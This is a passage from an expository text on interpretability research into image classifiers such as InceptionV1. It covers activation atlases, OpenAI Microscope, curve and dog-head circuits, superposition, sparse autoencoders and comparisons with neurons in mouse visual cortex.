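A larger test applied ten patches for each comparison to 1,000 training photographs with the original label. The answer changed to the competing label in about two out of five photographs. Choosing the best corner and the most effective size raised the share to about half. OpenAI's announcement reports a success rate of 45% for the noodles and as high as 93% for some patches based on double-purpose detectors.

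This is better evidence than the maps alone, because the researchers used a map to predict what a change to the input would do, and then made the change. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise. That comparison matters because "wok" is a natural second choice for a photograph of a frying pan, so covering part of the pan with anything might produce the same error.

It is harder to judge how much the map contributed. Someone who browsed ImageNet's photographs of woks might have thought of noodles without it. Hardly anyone would have guessed that adding a baseball could make the network label a whale as a shark, so that case is stronger evidence for the method. The authors tested only one network and noted that many comparisons reveal no useful patch, but they did not report how many of their guesses failed. They also did not compare people who used the map with people who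 looked only at photographs, as Borowski and colleagues later did for pictures of single neurons. Nobody had planted these flaws in advance, so the experiment could not measure how many others the map failed to reveal.

The patches interested the researchers because people had designed them from an understanding of the network. The researchers did not present them as an efficient attack. Adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes to fool a network, work far more reliably. In its announcement, OpenAI singled out the noodles, although other patches worked better, because the network had picked up something that accompanies a wok but doesn't make it one. OpenAI compared this to the errors that cause unfair or biased decisions about people.

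### What layout and averaging can distort

An atlas shows only the activations that the sampled photographs produced, so a flaw that appears only with unusual images will be missing from a map made from ordinary ones. The atlases usually used a million sampled vectors, but 100,000 were often enough, which suggests that the number of photographs matters less than whether they resemble the images of interest.

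Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two also loses a great deal of information. The layout depends on the algorithm's settings, and UMAP and t-SNE, an older alternative, can arrange the same vectors differently. "Activation Atlas" traces paths across the map along which, for instance, the number of people in the picture seems to grow. It warns that a smooth path on the map may not be smooth in the original space, so distances and routes on an atlas need independent checks.

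Averaging can create activation vectors that never occur. In the toy network, the vector is (2, 0) at a dark-to-bright edge and (0, 2) at a bright-to-dark one. If both fell into the same cell, their average would be (1, 1). No image can produce that vector, because B's weights are A's with the signs reversed, so the two neurons never fire at the same position. The software would still make a picture for the cell. In a real atlas, most vectors in a cell should be fairly similar, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Cells that are too large can also hide a rare feature among common ones.

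The researchers tried grouping the vectors with clustering algorithms instead, which should keep each average close to vectors that the network really produces. They found the resulting pictures "subjectively worse" and harder to interpret. They also wanted a map that users could zoom into, which is easier with a grid. They chose the grid partly because its pictures looked better, but that doesn't necessarily make them more faithful to the network.

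The atlas also doesn't show which neurons make up each combination, so it helps little in predicting what a new combination would do. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers, and the authors found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks. Every cell contains a synthetic image, and Geirhos and colleagues found that a network may process such an image quite differently from a photograph.

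### Lucid and OpenAI Microscope

Lucid, a library written mainly by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, produced many of these pictures. Google's 2018 article came with notebooks of runnable code so that readers could reproduce its diagrams or try the methods on other networks. Version 0.3 of Lucid let people use the same commands on 27 vision models. But covering a whole network one neuron at a time could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor.

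*Feature Visualization* (2017) included an appendix showing the units of InceptionV1 from layer 3a to layer 5b. In April 2020, the Clarity team did the same for several networks with Microscope, a website whose pictures all came from Lucid. Microscope's main contributors were Schubert, Petrov and Carter.

A user of Microscope chose a part of a network and a technique for examining it. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) lists feature visualization, DeepDream, dataset examples and synthetic tuning curves. Dataset examples were the pieces of training photographs that most activated a neuron. Synthetic tuning curves, an idea borrowed from neuroscience, plotted a neuron's response to a series of artificial test patterns. For an edge detector, the series might show the same edge at different angles.

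Not every technique worked at every level. Feature visualization, for example, applied to a single neuron but not to a whole layer.

OpenAI's conflicting counts of eight and nine networks carried over into the press. Synced gives eight and VentureBeat nine, while The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) reports eight but quotes text from the site that gives nine. Eight is the more likely number at launch, since The Next Web reported it despite having the figure of nine, but its reporter may have copied OpenAI's opening sentence. The difference could also come from how OpenAI counted variants. The site included InceptionV1, a version of ResNet, the standard AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and another AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs.

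OpenAI compared these networks to biology's model organisms, the few species, such as fruit flies, that many laboratories study so they can build on each other's results. Each neuron had its own web address. If a researcher claimed that neuron 4c:447 detects cars and that the network builds it from a wheel detector and a window detector, they could link to all three neurons, and readers could check within seconds what each one responds to. Checking whether the network builds the car detector from the other two would require the weights between them, which none of the four techniques displayed. The links also identified the exact network, which was useful because at least five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.

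### Use, extension and rebuilding

The easiest uses of Microscope to document are its makers' own. OpenAI said that quick browsing helped the team discover high-low frequency detectors, the neurons Schubert analysed that respond to changes of texture. OpenAI also wrote on the site, as quoted by VentureBeat, that it hoped neuroscientists would use Microscope.

The catalogue and the atlas both contributed to a study of CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons that respond to the same subject whether it is photographed, drawn or written. Goh and Petrov adapted Microscope to display CLIP, and Carter made atlases of its activations. When the study came out in March 2021, after Olah's departure, OpenAI added every neuron of one mid-sized CLIP model to Microscope, and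 the neurons shown in the article linked to their pages there.

The study also gives some idea of how much a neuron-by-neuron catalogue can explain. Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic. They could not make sense of the other 6%. These were the researchers' own judgments, and because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

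A catalogue of neurons would miss some of what a network knows, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. When the researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP, it could often recognize that a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. But they found no San Francisco neuron, and no obvious combination of neurons such as "California" plus "city". OpenAI concluded that the network probably stores this knowledge as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. A list with one entry per neuron would leave it out, but an atlas might show it if enough of the sampled images came from the city.

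It is unclear whether the original Microscope site is still online, but other people have rebuilt parts of it for InceptionV1. One site pairs a synthetic image of each neuron with the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most, and marks the part of each photograph that matters for the activation. Youngjin Shin's interactive playground, *Feature Visualization*, covers more than 1,500 units and lets users optimize for a channel, a single position or a label.

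For language models, the closest equivalent is Neuronpedia, a public website. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Its first data came partly from Superalignment, a later OpenAI safety project, and partly from Neuroscope, a similar catalogue by the researcher Neel Nanda. In an early experiment, members of the public wrote explanations of neurons and language models scored them. Neuronpedia has since added a viewer for a language model with unusually few connections, which also shows what each neuron reads from the rest of the network and writes back to it. Negative activations are also meaningful in this model, so the site lists the strongest positive and negative examples. One neuron has its highest activations on the Python keyword "for" and its lowest on the function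 "sorted".

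## Reading algorithms from the weights of one vision model

Microscope showed what each neuron in InceptionV1 responds to, but not how the network produces the response. That depends on the weights, which the Clarity team examined in its series on circuits. Distill's overview page describes a plan to go through the network neuron by neuron, trying to understand each one and its connections. The team got furthest with a family of ten neurons that detect curves.

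### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* argues that features are the basic units of a neural network, and that each corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. It also argues that the weights between features form circuits, and that people can study both features and circuits rigorously. A further claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, needs evidence from other networks. *Zoom In* describes these claims as deliberately speculative.

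A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In the toy network introduced at the start, the activation vector is (2, 0) at a dark-to-bright edge and (0, 2) at a bright-to-dark edge. The direction (1, 1) gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 for the first and 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2 for the second, so it detects both kinds of edge, while each neuron detects only one. A single neuron is also a direction, such as (1, 0), and the team worked with single neurons where it could.

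In 2020 many researchers doubted that networks contain meaningful features beyond simple edges. Some argued that image classifiers respond mainly to texture, or to patterns people can't perceive, and that other researchers had misread the neurons that looked meaningful. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors as a test case because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and hardly anyone disputed that networks detect edges. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are few enough layers from the pixels that a researcher can trace every connection back to the image.

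### Seven tests of a curve detector

The ten neurons are in layer mixed3b, or 3b for short, the fifth layer of the network. Each responds most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. *Curve Detectors* examines the first four in detail, mostly using neuron 3b:379.

The team started with feature visualization. The synthetic images for curve detectors always showed curves, even when the optimization included a reward for variety. The same reward had revealed the mixture of cats, foxes and cars in neuron 4e:55, so curve detectors probably don't respond about as strongly to anything else. The result doesn't rule out weaker responses to other stimuli.

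Photographs can reveal a neuron's weak responses. The strongest activations of neuron 3b:379 came from clear curves in the right orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The most negative totals, before ReLU sets them to zero, came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away. Many of the photographs that produced the strongest activations showed clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379 and made pictures of the results. The pictures showed the curves in the photographs.

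Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into four groups: curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve and unrelated. His labels matched the strong activations well. Neuron 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and these weak activations were harder to interpret. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency. If a neuron outputs 100 in 1% of cases and 1 in 20% of cases, the strong activations add 1 to its average output and the weak ones add only 0.2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

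That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated or opposing. "Curve Detectors" attributes this to labelling errors and noise. Many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves, which became visible when the team made pictures of what had excited the neuron, and the article calls 3b:379 a superhuman curve detector in such cases. This may be right, but it is a convenient argument because it treats disagreements between the neuron and the labeller as the labeller's mistakes. The hand-sorting is good evidence about strong activations but much weaker evidence about the rest.

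Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because the researchers know what each image contains. They varied orientation, radius, colour and background, and found that simple drawings could raise a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners produced weaker responses, and the more the team rounded a corner, the more strongly the neuron fired. These results are the best evidence that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to clocks or other things that tend to contain them. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

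The fourth test checks whether the ten neurons form a family. The team slowly rotated photographs that activated one neuron. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Rotation should not have produced such an orderly sequence if the neurons had been detecting ten different objects that happened to have curved outlines. The family had two large gaps in its coverage and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues explained them partly by a few "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations and help fill the gaps.

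The remaining three tests use the weights. The team checked whether the weights into a curve detector implement a method for finding curves, and whether later neurons use its output as expected. Neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors. This addresses the suspicion that people see curves in a curve detector's activity while the rest of the network uses that activity for something else. Finally, the team set a curve detector's weights by hand.

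Olah and colleagues accepted that the seven tests together could not rule out another, rare cause of firing. They concluded that curves make the neurons fire, that each neuron responds to curves at its own orientation, and that any other cause must be rare or weak.

### From early curves to later curves

InceptionV1 builds up its curve detectors over several layers. The first layer mostly contains detectors for edges and colour contrasts, and the second has edge detectors that tolerate small shifts in position. The third has detectors for lines and very small curves. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has early curve detectors, which supply much of the input to the curve detectors in mixed3b.

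A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. When both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve of that orientation, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. A simplified grid for an arch-shaped curve might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
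| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the early detector outputs 1 wherever it finds a small piece of arch, and the later neuron has a constant of −4. A large arch activates the early detector at the five positions with a weight of 1, so the total is 5 − 4 = 1 and the later neuron fires. A texture of small arches activates the early detector everywhere in the top two rows, so the total is 5 − 1.5 − 4 = −0.5 and the later neuron outputs zero. The later neuron fires when small pieces of arch are in the right places without the same pattern all around them.

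Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. This probably explains why, as *Curve Detectors* reports, the detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees and those in mixed3b don't respond. An upside-down curve might activate the matching early detector at 0.2 and the opposing one at 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the later neuron receives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and doesn't fire.

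Olah and colleagues displayed the weights from four early curve detectors, 90 degrees apart, to four later ones. There are 400 weights in sixteen grids, but a short rule describes most of what they do. Early detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation, and the pattern of weights rotates with the curve. The displayed weights are a simplification. In this part of the network, two sets of weights act in succession with a ReLU between them, and the team multiplied the two sets together and ignored the ReLU.

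The team chose these four neurons because they had clean weights and even spacing, so the example doesn't show how tidy a typical circuit is. Readers could check for cherry-picking in the team's online guide to the first five layers, which covered all 1,056 neurons. Clicking on a neuron brought up its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after, so readers could see how many circuits looked messier than the published ones.

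### Setting the weights by hand

Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues wrote that there were "many smaller weights we don't understand the role of". Small weights can matter if there are enough of them. A thousand weights of 0.01, all with the same sign, have as much effect as ten weights of 1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel out, and the typical combined effect is only about 0.3. A researcher who looks only at the large weights can't tell which is the case.

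Researchers also built a version of the circuit by hand, using rules they wrote from their understanding of the original, and did not train the result. According to Olah's 2020 talk, a small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* compares the artificial and natural neurons on drawn curves and reports that the artificial ones approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

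This is a demanding test, because an explanation missing an important step would probably have produced neurons that didn't detect curves. It shows that the rules the team identified are enough to produce most of the behaviour on drawn curves. It is less informative about the small weights in InceptionV1, which may account for the remaining differences or do something else. Different weights can produce similar outputs, so a working copy doesn't prove that the original works the same way; the evidence for that is the weights the team read from the original.

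### Dog heads facing left and right

The second detailed example in *Zoom In* is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads through three of these layers, and each set inhibits the other. The two sets then feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

If L is the evidence for a left-facing head and R the evidence for a right-facing one, a simplified version is

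left = max(0, L − R)

right = max(0, R − L)

head = left + right

The result is 1 when exactly one of L and R is 1, and 0 when both are 1. Engineers call this "exclusive or". The real circuit only partly behaves this way, and some neurons for eyes, fur and snouts bypass the two pathways and connect more directly to the later head detectors.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced something so orderly. The weights reflect where a dog's parts should be. For example, neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. A network could detect dog heads more crudely, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

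The team also tested the explanation by editing the network. In his talk, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This suggests that the detector contributed to the classification and didn't just fire when such animals appeared.

### Patterns that recur

The team found the same arrangements in many circuits and called them motifs, a term from biology. In the dog-head circuit, the network detects two cases separately and then combines them, a motif the team called "unioning over cases". The same motif appears in simple edge detection, where detectors for dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark edges feed into a neuron that responds to both.

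Another motif is equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is an image, f(x) is the list of ten activations, and g is a rotation by a tenth of a full turn. Rotating the image moves each activation to the next neuron in the list, though only approximately, because the family has gaps. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* describes similar families for size, colour and left-right reflection, and looser ones such as detectors for dog heads with short and long snouts.

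Equivariance makes a network easier to understand, because a researcher who understands one curve detector has a good idea of how the other nine work. To test whether the families were more than a convenient way of sorting neurons, the team trained a new network in which half the neurons were built in sets of 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very badly because the team had not tuned it, but it still learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur that resembled those in InceptionV1.

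### The cat and car neuron

Some neurons were hard to explain this way, including the polysemantic neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its synthetic images show whiskers and furry legs in some cases and shiny car fronts in others, which suggests that it isn't detecting something cats and cars share, such as a rounded shiny surface.

Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships. For example, if a neuron responds to both wheels and dog ears, its positive weight to a car neuron might exist because wheels are evidence for cars, but the same weight would also make dog ears count as evidence for cars. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their programme.

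A car detector in layer mixed4c suggested how single neurons come to respond to unrelated things. The neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of its view and windows at the top, and it seems to respond only to cars. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixture can't simply be a failure to tell them apart. The team called this superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Photographs rarely contain both a car and a dog, so later layers can usually still distinguish the two.

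### Fitting three features into two neurons

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example with two neurons and three colours. The colours correspond to the directions

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. (The neurons in this example can have negative outputs.) To read a colour back, take the dot product of the activation vector with that colour's direction and replace negative results with zero:

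| Colours present | Activation vector | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reading is perfect when only one colour is present. Adding more causes what researchers call interference. With two colours, each reading is half as strong as it should be, and with all three, the signals cancel out.

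Interference is much milder in a large layer, because high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles. In 500 dimensions, about the size of InceptionV1's middle layers, two random directions typically differ from a right angle by less than three degrees. Suppose every direction is a random list of 500 values, each +1 or −1. The probability that two of them have a cosine similarity beyond ±0.3 is less than

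2 · exp(−500 × 0.3² / 2) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

A set of 70,000 such directions contains about 2.4 billion pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap this much is below one. Some set of 70,000 directions must therefore have no such pair. A layer can't use them all at once, because many small overlaps add up, but it can store far more than 500 features if only a few are present at a time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage, Olah and others, tested whether training actually produces such arrangements. The researchers trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it. As *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, the network used the same weights W in both steps:

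x̂ = ReLU(WᵀW · x + b)

If W contains the three colour directions, the entries of WᵀW are 1 for each colour paired with itself and −1/2 for each pair of different colours. When b is zero, these entries give the readings in the table.

Superposition is worthwhile only if features are rare. Suppose each colour is present with probability p, independently of the others. Storing two colours in their own neurons and always guessing that the third is absent gives an average squared error of p. The three-arrow arrangement makes mistakes only when colours coincide, and its average error is

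1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each colour is present 10% of the time, the error is 0.1 with separate neurons and 0.0165 with superposition. At 60%, the errors are 0.6 and 0.864, so separate neurons are better. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the trained networks likewise packed in more features as the features became rarer, which increased interference, and they switched abruptly from one arrangement to another.

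These experiments make superposition a plausible explanation for neurons such as 4e:55, but they don't prove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites 2024 research in which polysemantic neurons formed even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. The car example is better evidence than the existence of polysemantic neurons alone, because it traces a feature from a single neuron into polysemantic ones, but it is only one example.

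### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

If features are spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find their directions. The usual tool is now a sparse autoencoder. It converts an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e · x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d · f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize

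‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i

The first part penalizes errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes the total activation of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Either the columns of W_d must have a fixed length or the penalty must account for their length. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening the columns.

In the colour example, green produces the vector (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains the green direction can rebuild this vector with a single activation of 1. A dictionary that contains only the neuron directions needs activations of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the colour directions over the neuron directions, even though the autoencoder is given no colour labels.

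In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, used this method to extract many interpretable features from a small one-layer language model. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), the independent researcher Liv Gorton applied it to InceptionV1, training autoencoders on the same five early layers whose neurons the Clarity team had sorted into families. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most of the others showed only background.

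Some of the resulting features matched known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations for which the team had found no neuron, filling gaps in the family. Gorton tested them with the team's method of drawn curves. The network could therefore detect curves in those orientations, but the team had missed this because it searched through single neurons.

The autoencoder also split one of the double-curve neurons, 3b:359, into a feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty, λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the idea that the neuron combines two separate features, but it also shows that the result depends on the λ the researcher chooses.

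Other neurons that had puzzled the Clarity team also became clearer. The autoencoder split one second-layer neuron, which the team had been unable to categorize, into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. Gorton presented these as examples and did not attempt a systematic test. To save computing power, she had trained each autoencoder for mixed3a and mixed3b on only one of the layer's parallel branches. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so the method probably missed some.

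In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) moved on to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often have many features that never activate. Bozoukov used a version that keeps the 32 largest feature activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. In mixed4b he found features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed into a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds into features for white fluffy dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The way the left and right features combine looks much like the dog-head circuit, but with features instead of neurons.

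*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so their success doesn't show that superposition caused the problem. They provide a second description of the activations and leave any superposition in the network unchanged. Nobody has a list of the true features to compare that description with, so its accuracy remains uncertain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the basic question of when features can be recovered correctly as still partly open.

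*Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes another way to deal with polysemantic neurons. PURE, a 2024 method by Dreyer and colleagues, separates a neuron's meanings by tracing the different circuits that activate it. For the cat and car neuron, it would separate the connections that respond to whiskers from those that respond to shiny metal. PURE is closer to the Clarity team's original approach because it starts from the weights.

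### How much of InceptionV1 the team explained

In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision, the first five layers. Early vision has 1,056 neurons, so this would mean the team understood about 850 neurons there and about 2,150 in the later layers, where the more complex features are. Those 2,150 are only about a quarter of the neurons in the later layers.

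These figures are the team's own judgements, and the amount of evidence behind them varied widely. The team studied a few families of neurons for months but gave many early-vision neurons only a few minutes each. Understanding what a neuron responds to is only the first step, and the team explained far fewer circuits than neurons. Olah told his audience that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network".

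An obvious objection to the approach was that it was slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Even at one month for every ten neurons, InceptionV1 would take more than 80 years, and it was already a small network by 2020. They replied that they had understood the basics of the curve family at first glance, and that a synthetic image and some photographs are usually enough to see what a neuron does. But a quick look relies on the kind of evidence whose limits Geirhos and colleagues later exposed. It would also have missed the gaps in the curve family and the fragile responses to tiny changes.

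Later researchers automated some of the work. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method that removes weights from a network while preserving one neuron's responses to a chosen set of images. For a neuron that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, the researchers found separate circuits for the two. When they divided the same images at random, both halves produced the same circuit, so the separation was not an artefact of pruning. For a circle detector, they found separate circuits for arcs at different rotations, but a shared one for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation.

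People no longer have to sort features into families entirely by hand, either. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to take activations from an upright image and predict those for 32 rotated and reflected versions. Two features belong to the same family if the predictions for one match those for the other after a rotation or reflection. On mixed3b, the resulting groups largely agreed with the families the Clarity team had proposed. The method also detected that a line looks the same after half a turn and a curve only after a full turn.

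Such work has moved from single neurons to features, which makes Olah's estimate hard to update. His 3,000 neurons were a share of a known total, but nobody knows how many features InceptionV1 has. Bozoukov's autoencoders had room for 16 times as many features as there were neurons. For a layer of about 500 neurons, that is about 8,000 possible features, nearly as many as there are neurons in the entire network.

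## Checks in other networks and in animal brains

The Clarity team's findings might have applied only to InceptionV1, but auditors need knowledge that carries over to networks nobody has examined yet. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made a claim they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If true, this would help auditors a great deal.

### What the team had seen by 2020

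Researchers already agreed that the first layer of a network trained on photographs learns Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that respond to edges at a particular angle. The team had also seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A couple of simple features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" and wrote that they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks.

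Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated. The team thought this could be misleading, because neurons that detect different features can also be highly correlated. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 10 show other furry animals. A fur detector in one network would fire for all 110 and a dog detector in another would fire for the 100 dogs, giving a correlation of about 0.95. Better evidence would come from studying a feature closely in several networks and then checking whether the same pattern of weights produces it in each.

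If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues thought research on circuits could continue either way, but much less efficiently in the second case.

They also proposed testing universality in animal brains. Finding an unfamiliar feature in an artificial network and then in an animal's brain would be "extremely strong evidence" for it. Curve detectors couldn't provide such a test, since neuroscientists already believed that brains have them. Some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

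### High-low frequency detectors

Fine textures such as fur and small print have high frequencies, and a blurred background has low ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1 that respond to high frequencies on one side of their field of view and low frequencies on the other. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees.

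Many of the photographs that activate them show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neurons also respond where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, and sometimes where there is no boundary between objects. In drawn test images, the researchers varied the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies, and each neuron responded only to a limited range of orientations.

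The weights show how the network builds these detectors. Most of the strongest inputs come from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. All 15 detectors use the same two groups and differ in where they look for each. A simplified detector for fine texture on the left is

response = max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left − 1)

Here H is 1 where the texture is fine, L is 1 where it is coarse, and both are otherwise 0. With fur on the left and a blurred lawn on the right, the response is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With fur on both sides, the two H terms cancel and the response is 0. With the lawn on the left and the fur on the right, the response is also 0.

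The next layer uses these neurons mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to the family, eight help detect boundaries. They usually respond similarly whichever side has the finer texture.

The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also separated the incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 into two main components, and in each network one component responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones. A bottleneck between the two layers might have forced InceptionV1's weights into two such groups, but the other networks have no such bottleneck. These results add to the 2020 evidence by showing that the neurons are built similarly as well as responding similarly. The article doesn't report how many networks the team searched,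 and all of the examples are convolutional networks trained on photographs. Cameras blur backgrounds, so this cue is useful to any network trained on photographs.

### Two-part neurons in mice

Mice provide a more independent test because their visual systems were not trained to label photographs. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, studied neurons in the first area of the mouse cortex to process vision. They wanted to know how much an image can change and still excite the same neuron, and were not looking for high-low frequency detectors.

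Feature visualization needs a gradient, which nobody can compute for a living neuron. The researchers therefore trained an artificial network to imitate the real neurons and computed the gradient there:

1. They showed an awake mouse 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons through a microscope.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image.
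3. For each neuron, they synthesized the image with the highest predicted response. They then made 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while still reaching at least 85% of that response.
4. The next day, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

The varied images excited real neurons almost as strongly as predicted. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, they produced on average 75% of the response to each neuron's best image. The images for many neurons had two distinct parts. One always showed the same pattern in the same place, and the other showed a texture. The neuron responded to almost any piece cut from that texture.

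To check this description, the researchers built new images from a fixed pattern and random pieces of texture. These images produced 86% of the response to the varied images. Images made entirely of texture produced only 31%, so the fixed pattern matters.

For about three quarters of the neurons, the texture had a higher frequency than the fixed part. In photographs of birds, the researchers then replaced the bird and its background with stripes. According to the model, 99% of the neurons responded most to an image that contained a boundary. For 39% of neurons, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency, and for another 38% they differed in both frequency and angle. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in a University of Göttingen news release that such differences help separate an object from its background.

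Ding and colleagues tested the two-part structure on living neurons, but tested the preference for boundaries only in the model. That model is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, so some of its preferences might come from the network and not the mouse. They repeated the synthesis with a different type of model and got similar images, which reduces this concern.

The researchers note in their discussion that the two-part neurons closely resemble high-low frequency detectors. The abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), went further and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract omits that sentence. The more cautious version seems right, because the match is only partial. InceptionV1's detectors combine general detectors of fine and coarse texture,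 whereas the mouse neurons prefer particular textures. When the researchers replaced a neuron's texture with one that suited another neuron, the response fell to 74%.

The study also used a map of the connections between mouse neurons, but did not test whether the two-part neurons receive separate high-frequency and low-frequency inputs. It is therefore stronger evidence that the feature is universal than that the circuit is. Still, the Clarity team had described an unfamiliar feature in artificial networks before neuroscientists found something similar in a brain. The two groups were not entirely separate, since Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, had discussed links to neuroscience with the Clarity team before *Zoom In* appeared.

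### An agent that plays a video game

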